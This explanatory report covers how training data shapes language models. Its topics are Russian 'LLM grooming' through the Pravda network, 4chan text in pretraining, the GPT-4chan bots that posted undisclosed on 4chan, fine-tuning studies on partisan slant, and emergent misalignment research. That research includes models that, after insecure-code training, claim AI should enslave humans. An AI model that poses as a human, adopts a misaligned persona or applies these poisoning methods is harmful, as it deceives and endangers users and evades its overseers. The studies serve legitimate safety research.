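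Some campaigns are meant to have this effect. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, the plans included imitation Wikipedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, to influence search engines and chatbots. The documents are good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of success, since contractors have an incentive to overstate their results to justify their budgets.

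### Telling training from retrieval

A chatbot can repeat a Pravda story because the story was in its training data or because it has just found the story online. NewsGuard's report does not distinguish between the two. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, only weeks before NewsGuard published. That was too little time to pretrain and release a model, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through a web search. Mistral almost certainly also used a web search for the village in GDI's example, which Russia claimed in July 2026 and Mistral described as captured in August.

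In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. Those answers could have come from training data or other websites, or Gemini could have made them up. The number of Pravda links measures retrieval, so a low number is little evidence of whether grooming has worked on the training data.

A better test would ask the same questions with web search on and off, using claims that were already old when training ended. Errors that appear only with search on came from retrieval, and the rest came from the model itself. The test should also cover several languages, because the Chinese results suggest that a trained-in tilt will be strongest in languages where little other text competes with the state's, and English has the most competing text.

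Knowing which country a model was adapted for is no substitute for testing it. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) examined open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation and the Russian-oriented one was the strongest. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine, but concluded that outsiders have too little access to data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

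An operator can block websites from search results. GDI tested this by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which reduced the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim as before (10 and 13 of the 34, too few to show a difference), possibly because other sites carried the same claims. Blocking sites from search also can't remove what a model has already learned, so some developers prefer to filter the text before pretraining.

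### Toxic text that made a model easier to clean

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) complicates the case for filtering bad text out of pretraining data. The researchers pretrained a series of small models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and scored its output from 0 to 100 with Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector.

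The table gives the scores for a set of prompts about minorities and other groups. Lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was the more toxic of the two before treatment, but it was less toxic than the other model after every treatment. The same reversal occurred with a second set of prompts.

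The explanation that Li and colleagues offer concerns how a model stores concepts. While it processes text, a model represents it as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a particular direction in the space of those numbers. Steering pushes the numbers away from that direction as the model writes. If the direction for toxicity nearly coincides with the direction for something harmless, the push damages both. They measure this overlap as

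entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. The value is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare concept dropped sharply as its share of the training data grew. A model that has read plenty of abuse seems likewise to keep abuse more separate from everything else, and so it is easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the internal numbers recognised toxic text slightly better in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.

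Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then began to increase. The best share could be quite different for a much larger model, and the researchers advise developers to find it by experiment. Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65.

A toxicity score may also miss politely worded extremist text, such as the earlier sentence about the islanders' vote. So although the experiment supports keeping some abusive text in pretraining to control abuse, the same may not hold for calm arguments in favour of violence.

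### When filtering makes sense

The benefit of training on 4chan text depends on steering the model. Li and colleagues also attacked their models with prompts that software had optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the one trained with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% and 38.5% of the time. Training on 4chan text offered no protection without steering, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave steering off. Developers who run a chatbot on their own servers can reasonably keep some toxic text in the data, but those who plan to release the unsteered base model have a much stronger reason to filter it out.

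According to Li and colleagues, Longpre and others found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. The weaker recognition matters for platforms that want to use a model as a moderator.

Toxicity filters do little to stop state propaganda, because most of it is polite. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a different approach, used for a multilingual model. The developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the data in every language, then filtered Russian-language text by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on certain subjects, so Russian web text on those subjects reflects one permitted view rather than a real consensus. As far as they know, nobody had trained a language model this way before.

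Filtering by topic can catch documents that a blocklist of known sites would miss. In the Chinese data, 88% of the documents that matched state-coordinated media came from outside the known government and news sites. But if the filter cannot tell the state's articles from those of exiled or independent journalists writing in Russian about the same events, it discards both, and the model must answer Russian questions on the subject from text in other languages. To find out whether the filter is worthwhile, a developer would need to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare their answers in Russian.

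### From favouring a government to inciting violence

Waight and colleagues measured which of two answers was more favourable to a government. An answer that calls China a democracy is open to dispute, but it does not urge anyone to act and would not count as incitement under any of the legal tests. One tilted model might praise a government's institutions but refuse to defend a massacre, while another might begin to excuse one. Both could have the same favourability score, because it records only which answer was more favourable.

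Some of the Pravda network's claims come closer to inciting violence. A story that American laboratories in Ukraine are making biological weapons to use against Slavs accuses an enemy of planning mass murder. Benesch calls this form "accusation in a mirror", and it can make violence seem like self-defence. A chatbot that repeated such a story as fact to a frightened reader near the front line might be producing dangerous speech. The audits count it together with claims that Ukraine's president banned a social network, so a regulator cannot tell from their totals how often dangerous claims appear.

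Researchers could adapt the Llama experiment to fill this gap. Alongside the 144 questions about leaders and institutions, they could ask each version of the model whether force against protesters was justified, or whether citizens should attack people whom the state calls traitors. Favourability might rise by 30 points while those answers stayed the same. Graham and colleagues' question about violent revolution was closer to this test, but they put it to a model they had fine-tuned on partisan answers rather than one trained on the text of a government's newspapers.

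## What fine-tuning on extremist or openly partisan text does

Fine-tuning needs far less text and computing power than pretraining, so a hobbyist or a small political group can do it. Since 2019, researchers have fine-tuned models on manifestos, forum posts and slanted answers to survey questions. Their experiments measured different things, although people often cite the results together as proof that such training makes a model dangerous. A fine-tuned model may imitate a movement's style, take its side or call for violence on its behalf.

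Suppose someone in the invented fishing country fine-tunes a model on posts from a militant mainland forum. The model may learn the forum's style and write about the price of cod in its slang. It may also adopt a stance and answer a neutrally worded question by saying that islanders should lose the vote. Neither change is incitement, and either can occur without the other. A parodist's model could use the slang to mock the militants, and another model could argue against letting islanders vote in the prose of a law journal.

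### GPT-2 and GPT-3 at the Middlebury Institute

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version for nine months, fearing uses such as fake news and automated abuse. During that time it gave access to several outside groups, including a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the centre's first results. Its researchers assembled four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each.

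The researchers had no reliable way to score ideology, so they compared words. They listed the ten most distinctive terms in each model's output and checked whether software that groups texts by topic could tell the four models apart. They concluded that GPT-2 picked up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly and could write consistent text. But both measures depend on vocabulary and subject matter, and would probably separate four models trained on cookery, chess, gardening and sailing just as well. The results are therefore good evidence that the models imitated their training text, but only weak evidence that their output took a particular ideological stance.

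The centre also ran GROVER, an existing detector of machine-written text, on the output. It missed most of the fine-tuned models' text but almost never flagged human writing. Such a detector can still help show whether a machine is writing the posts of an account that posts a lot. For example, if it flagged a hypothetical 2% of machine-written posts and 0.1% of human ones, it would flag about ten of 500 posts by a machine and one or none of 500 by a person.

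McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, recall that fine-tuned models needed more hours of training for each change of ideology or format. A white supremacist model could not easily produce Islamist text, and a model they had trained on mass shooters' manifestos kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto whatever the prompt.

GPT-3, which the same centre tested in 2020, could take on a style and viewpoint from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked it about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, without any examples, it gave neutral and mostly accurate answers. One answer was that there was no evidence that the theory's anonymous source worked in military intelligence. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the question about the source, GPT-3 answered that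 the source was a government insider. Its other answers also stayed within the theory. With other prompts, it continued neo-Nazi forum threads in several voices and wrote antisemitic comments in Russian.

GPT-3 expressed two opposite stances on QAnon, but it expressed the conspiratorial one only while the prompt contained examples, which a fine-tuned model does not need.

McGuffie and Newhouse went further and judged that GPT-3's text could help to radicalise people. They compared it with four features that earlier research associates with online radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. Their conclusion is the informed opinion of two specialists, since they did not show the text to any readers. They recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe the text. OpenAI had monitored public forums after releasing GPT-2 and found discussion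 of misuse but no direct misuse. It cautioned that governments and other skilled groups would be harder to observe.

In 2020, people could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI, whose safeguards McGuffie and Newhouse considered strong. They worried more about copies without safeguards. Today people can download open-weight models far more capable than GPT-3 and fine-tune them privately. v2ray, a pseudonymous enthusiast, has used 4chan posts, though not from its political board, to fine-tune a model 16 times the size of the largest GPT-2. The brittleness of models in 2019 therefore no longer offers much protection.

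### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan, a model he had made by fine-tuning the open-weight model GPT-J on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Li and colleagues later used posts from the same board in their pretraining experiment.

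Kilcher then let the model post on the board without telling its users. His ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, or 10% of all posts there, according to Mellor. Many users took the bots for people, and some suspected a government agent or a whole team. Users became suspicious because one apparent resident of the Seychelles was posting in every thread. The bots also posted blank messages, because the model had learned from posts that contained only a picture but could not attach pictures itself. According to Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022), Kilcher adjusted the bots and redeployed them after users had identified them as bots. Users kept accusing one another of being bots after he had removed them.

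The episode showed that a fine-tuned model could pass as human in a real extremist setting, at least for a while. The board made this easier because its posters are anonymous and have no history to check, and its readers expect abuse and nonsense from one another. Kilcher described some of the bots' statements as incoherent.

It is less clear how much of the output was hateful. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's download page, one critic reports entering four harmless tweets and getting offensive or conspiratorial text from three of them. She estimated from this that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Her estimate may be right, but three out of four is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%, and the bots were replying to 4chan users, not to harmless tweets.

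Kilcher also said that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful, because it beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, rejected this interpretation. GPT-4chan still did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so it may just have lost some misconceptions and begun answering at random. On the open questions, the test counts a true but irrelevant answer as truthful, so a model can score well without answering the question.

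Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had exposed people, including teenagers and members of the groups under attack, to discriminatory text without their knowledge or consent. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment. Kilcher called it a prank and asked for one concrete instance of harm that other available models, or a list of swear words, could not have caused.

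Kilcher's critics did not give him the example of harm he asked for. The Gradient thought the demand absurd, likening it to publishing a kit for making malware and then pointing out a few days later that nobody had reported any damage. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought it possible that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge. Neither side measured any effect on readers, so the evidence cannot settle the dispute. If people posted as much as usual, the bots increased the volume of posts by about 11%. Whether they increased the amount of inciting text depends on how many posts urged violence, which neither Mellor nor The Gradient reports. Kilcher kept logs of the bots' exchanges but dropped his initial plan to write a paper about them. To look for an effect, someone could have compared human replies in threads the bots joined with those in similar threads without bots.

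The chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosted the model, at first kept it available for download but switched off the feature for trying it online. He reasoned that the model might help researchers study the forum text that other models already learn from. Within days the company restricted access, and it soon disabled downloads. In ykilcher's *Conditions for availability*, a later discussion on the same site, a staff member said the company would block the model indefinitely because it had found no licence or access control that would limit it to research. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

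### Expert judgments of synthetic propaganda

Unlike the users of 4chan, the academics in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele and colleagues, 2024) took part in a controlled test. Experts in that study attributed 87% of fake paragraphs to Islamic State. In its second half, specialists in the language of incel forums judged posts written in that style. Incels are men who blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships, and their forums have a dense private slang.

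The 87% comes from a task in which the experts did not know a machine had written some of the text. In a second task they knew this, and CREST reports they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers. Baele and colleagues report high credibility scores for the magazine paragraphs and the forum posts.

These scores describe a model working with a human editor. Only a small minority of the output was highly credible without editing. Most of the other usable output needed small corrections from someone who knew the movement's language, such as fixing a story's geography. The model handled insulting names and short anecdotes well but became less coherent as a text grew longer, and the survey used paragraphs and posts rather than whole articles. The 87% is also harder to interpret because CREST's summary does not give the rate at which experts wrongly attributed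 unrelated text to Islamic State. Experts who tended to attribute any text to the group would also score highly on fake paragraphs.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning is necessary. McGuffie and Newhouse, at Middlebury, thought that a few examples in a prompt were enough to produce text that would pass as genuine in far-right communities. CREST maintains that each movement's language is so specific that readers will quickly spot a fake unless the model was fine-tuned on it. Neither study gave the same readers both kinds of text, so neither settles the question. Models have since improved a great deal, so fine-tuning probably matters less for style than it did in 2022. GPT-4chan suggests another difficulty for propagandists, because much of what made users suspicious was the bots' behaviour rather than their language.

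### One hundred slanted answers

The best evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's stance comes from lawful partisan text. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write about 6,000 questions on six American political topics, including immigration and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The answers did not name their political side. They fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on roughly 1,000 answers from one side about one topic, then questioned the models about all six.

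GPT-4 labelled each reply as left, right or neutral, and the researchers calculated a score for each topic:

*S* = share of right-leaning replies − share of left-leaning replies.

A model that gives 60 left-leaning, 30 neutral and 10 right-leaning replies out of 100 scores −0.5. The ideological shift is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it, so it can range from −2 to 2.

Both models moved in the direction of their training on most topics, including topics the training answers didn't cover. GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning replies about science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Some of its shifts on economic questions were close to 2, meaning that nearly all its replies went from left-leaning to right-leaning. The researchers had removed training questions that touched on a second topic, so overlap between topics is unlikely to explain why the effect spread.

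They then tested how little slanted text was enough to slant the model's answers on other topics, training only Llama-2-7B and only on answers about gender and sexuality. One hundred answers were enough in five of the six combinations of topic and slant. After 100 left-leaning answers, the model's scores on the economy and race were close to −1, and its score on immigration fell from near neutral to about −0.7. After 100 right-leaning answers, it moved clearly to the right on the economy and race, but hardly at all on immigration.

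In a separate test, the researchers mixed 1,000 slanted answers into about 52,000 general-purpose ones, and the model still shifted substantially. The often-quoted figure of 2% comes from this test. The smaller test used only 100 slanted answers, and this result does not show that 100 would have been enough if they had made up just 2% of the mixture. It also leaves open whether the number of slanted answers matters more than their share. The difference matters to a developer with a million training examples, because 2% of them is 20,000.

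Slanted training shifted GPT-3.5 more than Llama-2-7B, and in a further comparison it shifted larger models more than smaller ones. These results are a reason not to expect more capable models to resist such training. But the comparison between GPT-3.5 and Llama is a weak test of capability on its own, because the two models also had different developers and fine-tuning procedures.

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the replies, so familiar phrasing might have influenced its grades. The researchers checked the grades against those of three people and two other models and found high agreement. They also gave the fine-tuned models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 human-written items, and the scores again moved in the direction of the training. A larger concern is that the researchers prompted the models to take a clear position reflecting a distinct political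 ideology, so the scores may exaggerate the slant that an ordinary user would see.

Results from newer models give some support to the main finding. The version of GPT-4.1 that Graham and colleagues fine-tuned also shifted on subjects outside its training. However, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found no effect of political content. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues trained on direct answers to opinion questions, which resemble the test much more closely than other political writing does.

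### Calls for violence

None of the experiments on extremist text, nor the one by Chen and colleagues, measured how often a fine-tuned model urges violence.

| Study | Style | Stance | Calls for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury, GPT-2 | Imitated, judging by words and topics | Not separated from vocabulary | Not counted |
| Middlebury, GPT-3 (prompts only) | Imitated, in the researchers' judgment | Changed while slanted examples were in the prompt | Some samples justified violence, but no count |
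| GPT-4chan | Many users took the bots for people | Not tested | Not counted |
| Baele and colleagues | Experts found it credible | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Not tested | Changed, including on untrained topics | No category for them |

The scoring that Chen and colleagues used could not have revealed a rise in such calls. Right-leaning replies add to the score and left-leaning replies subtract from it, by an amount that does not depend on whether they propose violence. A proposal to attack the tax office, for example, adds as much as a proposal to lower taxes.

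Counting violent replies before and after fine-tuning would not by itself isolate the effect of the ideology. Chen and colleagues cite work by Qi and others, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user does not intend it. A fine-tuned model might therefore comply with more requests for violent text, whatever ideology it has learned. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third version of the model, fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text.

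Suppose the original model urges violence in 2 of 1,000 replies, the version trained on harmless text in 20, and the version trained on extremist text in 30. Of the 28 additional replies after training on extremist text, 18 would also have appeared after training on harmless text, so only 10 can be attributed to the extremist content.

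## How moderate partisan text can produce extreme answers

Chen and colleagues trained their models on answers to openly political questions, so the change in the models' politics is not very surprising. Graham and colleagues used much milder training sets of 50 to 200 answers each, on subjects such as corporate tax, country music and office policy. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 nevertheless gave more partisan answers about prisons, schools and medicine, and some extreme ones when the researchers asked provocative questions.

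### Measuring the shift

A Claude model wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of the 200 economics questions in the main experiment. On the best way to raise revenue, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the cost of taxing capital, the left-leaning one stresses how much wealth the richest hold, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. They fine-tuned other copies on 62 practical questions about business finance, 50 answers from an imaginary workplace consultant who blamed problems on systems rather than individuals, and 100 short statements of musical taste. The statements in one music set expressed a preference for country, and those in its counterpart expressed a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop.

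They then asked every copy about ten political subjects other than economics. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). The ideological shift is again the score after training minus the score before it, this time averaged over several answers to each question. A negative shift here means a move to the right, whereas on Chen and colleagues' scale it meant a move to the left. This scale is also half as wide as theirs, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

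Suppose the original model answers a question about prison sentences five times and scores 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, a mean of 0.60. After training, it scores 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, a mean of 0.40. The mean shifts by −0.20, but this doesn't show how the change is spread across answers. The shift would be the same if a third of the answers fell from 0.60 to 0 and the rest didn't change. A few extreme answers matter more for incitement risk than a slight change in all of them.

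The original model averaged 0.58, slightly left of centre on a scale where higher scores are further left. Training on right-leaning economics answers shifted the average by −0.186, to near 0.4, and training on left-leaning ones shifted it by +0.168, to above 0.7. A later table in the same paper puts the size of both shifts at about 0.20. The right-trained copy moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

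The more commercial training sets had nearly as large an effect. The workplace answers shifted the model by +0.152, and the business finance answers shifted it by −0.135 or +0.131, depending on their slant. A company could plausibly fine-tune a model on such text without any political purpose.

### Other judges and a balanced control

GPT-4.1 was judging answers from altered copies of itself, so three other models rescored the answers. The new judges almost always agreed about the direction of a shift but not about its size. Their figures ranged from −0.14 to −0.21 for the right-trained copy and from +0.15 to +0.24 for the left-trained one. These results can't show whether left-leaning or right-leaning text has the stronger effect.

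In a further test, which needed no judge, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, the right-trained copy 42% and the left-trained copy 86%, averaged over both orders of the answers. An earlier run always put the right-leaning answer first. Because the right-trained copy tended to choose whichever answer came first, that run overstated its shift by about 40%. On 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, the two copies also moved in the expected directions, but only slightly.

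The copy trained on balanced answers also moved to the right, by 0.05, which complicates the right-wing half of the result. On the Political Compass Test, whose economic scale runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the original model scored −8.38, the right-trained copy −4.00 and the balanced copy −3.50. The two copies also matched German political parties almost equally well on a voting-advice quiz. Textbook economics may lie to the right of GPT-4.1's usual answers, in which case some of the rightward movement has little to do with the slant of the training text. The shifts relative to the balanced copy, calculated from the later table, are about −0.15 for right-leaning answers and +0.25 for left-leaning ones.

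### How extreme the answers became

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 questions to draw out hard-right views, such as racist and antisemitic claims, and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, such as excuses for communist atrocities or revolutionary violence. A judge scored how extreme the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
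| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Workplace consultant | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Music, country | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music, pop and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The judge rated how firmly each answer resisted the extreme view, and the extremity score is 1 minus that rating. An answer that declines the premise with a brief explanation scores between 0.2 and 0.4, and a refusal without an explanation scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Only answers that score above 0.6 partly or fully accept the extreme view. An average of 0.37 could therefore come from a model whose refusals had merely become terse, or from a mixture of firm rebuttals and outright endorsements.

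In the paper's examples, some answers endorsed claims about race. When asked only what it thought about Black people, the right-trained copy attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Another copy, trained on a conversational rewrite of the same economics answers, endorsed a pseudoscientific claim about race, genes and intelligence when the researchers asked about an author known for such arguments.

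The table also suggests that part of the increase did not come from the slant. The balanced copy scored as high as the right-trained one on hard-right questions, and the right-trained copy scored higher on hard-left questions than on hard-right ones. The researchers later reran the hard-right questions with five answers each instead of three. On the table's scale, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced copy 0.29 and the right-trained copy 0.40. The slant raised the score, but training on balanced economics alone produced more than half of the increase.

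The country music training set produced the highest score in the table. Its answers were short, blunt opinions, and a model trained to answer bluntly about hip-hop may answer bluntly about everything. This explanation is untested because there was no balanced music set for comparison.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on human-written question-and-answer pages from think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute on the right and the Economic Policy Institute on the left. The mean shifts were modest, at −0.07 and +0.11. The share of answers to the provocative questions that scored 0.7 or more is a more useful figure for judging risk, and it rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning pages and to 5.1% after training on the left-leaning ones. The two sets differed in size and subject, and the researchers trained only one model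 on each, so the gap between 24.7% and 5.1% is not a fair comparison of right and left.

### Prompting, a second model and neutral data

To find out what training adds, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers in its system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on every topic. On new economics questions, these examples had nearly as much effect as training. For the right-leaning set, the effect was −0.21 with the examples and −0.26 with training. For the left-leaning set, it was +0.17 with the examples and +0.24 with training.

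On other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt shifted the model by about +0.15, compared with +0.20 for training. Right-leaning examples shifted it by only −0.01, compared with −0.20 for training. Graham and colleagues suggest that developers could use such prompts to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute. That would have worked for the left-leaning answers, but it would have missed almost all of the shift caused by training on the right-leaning ones.

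The effect was weaker in Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google. Training on right-leaning economics text shifted its answers by −0.04 and left-leaning text by +0.09, while balanced text shifted them by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning text did. But when Gemma had to choose between two answers, the copy trained on right-leaning text chose the left-leaning answer 21% of the time, compared with 32% for the copy trained on balanced text and 39% for the original model. The effect therefore occurs in both Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

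The researchers diluted each set of 200 economics answers with 200 neutral answers about programming and everyday tasks. The leftward shift fell by half, to +0.10, but was still significant on all ten subjects. The rightward shift almost vanished, at −0.02, and remained significant only for the environment and science. They attribute this to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which works against right-leaning training and makes it easier to dilute. On hard-right questions, dilution reduced the right-trained copy's extremity score from 0.40 to 0.22. The researchers did not repeat the hard-left questions, so it is unknown whether neutral data reduces a left-trained model's tolerance of revolutionary violence.

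### The kind of person who would write this

The leading explanation is that training a model on a set of answers makes it write like the kind of person who would have given them. Pretraining text comes from millions of writers, and a writer's opinion on one issue tends to predict their opinions on others. In American text, a writer who argues that taxes on capital destroy investment is more likely than average to favour long prison sentences. If a model has learned this pattern, training it on the tax opinion may also make it more likely to favour long prison sentences. Researchers call such a cluster of traits a persona.

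A small calculation shows how mild text could have a large effect. Let *r* be how many times likelier a conservative economist is than a neutral one to write a given answer. After *n* such answers,

new odds = old odds × *rⁿ*.

If the odds that the writer is conservative start at 1 to 100, and a conservative is only twice as likely as anyone else to give each answer, then ten answers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about 10 to 1. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty for improbable words, without carrying out this calculation. Moving towards a persona that makes all 200 answers more probable is an efficient way to reduce that penalty.

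A persona can explain why a model's politics shift on many subjects, but the same reasoning shows that it explains extreme answers less well. A conservative economist with racist views and one without them might write identical answers about capital taxes. In that case *r* is 1, and no number of such answers changes the odds between them. Extreme answers may also require training to have weakened the model's tendency to reject extreme premises.

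Some results fit the idea of a persona well. One copy of GPT-4.1, trained on a connoisseur's haughty defence of classical music, gave conservative answers about transgender people and left-leaning ones about the environment. That mixture is closer to the views of a certain kind of professor than to a party programme. The models' choices between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, fit the idea badly. The right-trained copy picked right, clockwise and similar options 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the left-trained copy and 47% for the original. This looks more like an association with the words "right" and "left" than a trait of any kind of person.

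Cultural associations do not always produce the expected political shift. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to name sports teams from America's coastal states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the South. The coastal copy should have become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Instead, both moved away from the original model in similar ways, becoming more supportive of both gun rights and abortion.

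When Terry asked the copies to explain their more unusual answers, some explanations were nonsense and others contradicted the answers. The training may have made the model less coherent, or taught it to state opinions where it had previously declined to. A team's name also reveals far less about a writer than a reasoned paragraph on taxation does.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known evidence for personas comes from computer programming. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original model. For GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The harmful answers included claims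 that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

Betley and colleagues trained a control model on the same flawed code, but in its training examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. This model did not become similarly harmful. They concluded that both the content of the training examples and the intent they imply matter.

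Researchers could run a similar control on partisan text by pairing the same economics answers with questions that ask what a free-market economist would say. If the persona explanation is right, the shift on other subjects should be smaller, because the answers would no longer look like the model's own opinions. Graham and colleagues did not include this control.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the persona inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal numbers into features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car repair made one feature much more active. In ordinary text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening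 it made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the models trained on bad advice made them safer. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

This kind of misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of correct code reduced the insecure-code model's rate of harmful answers to 0.1%. Political shifts may be harder to reverse, since an equal quantity of neutral data removed only half of the leftward shift. The two remedies are not strictly comparable, though, because the OpenAI team applied the correct code after the harmful training, while Graham and colleagues mixed neutral answers into the training itself.

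The form of the training text may matter as much as its content. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. In one model, strengthening one feature made 62% of answers harmful, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model harmful, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did.

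Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written wording made the difference. The think-tank experiment suggests it was the form, because people had written its question-and-answer pages, which still shifted GPT-4.1. This evidence is indirect, since that experiment measured politics rather than general harmfulness, but it is a reason not to assume that partisan articles would have the same effect as partisan answers.

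*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training rather than bringing out a new character. Erosion cannot fully explain emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also found misalignment in models that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also cannot explain why training on left-leaning and right-leaning answers moves a model in opposite directions. Erosion could explain why training on balanced economics made GPT-4.1 more tolerant of extreme premises, but the left-trained and right-trained copies both became slightly better at correcting users with dangerous delusions, which would be unexpected if they had generally become less cautious. The evidence best fits a combination in which a persona sets the direction of the answers and some loss of resistance makes them more extreme.

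### A partisan direction inside a model

If a model uses some of the same internal components for its opinions on different subjects, training it on one subject could change its opinions on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for such shared components in four open-weight models, using the training data from Chen and colleagues. They compared left-trained and right-trained copies of the models and identified the neurons, the small computing units inside a model, whose activity differed most. About 4% differed regardless of the training topic. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the original model, the original model's answers moved to the right across topics.

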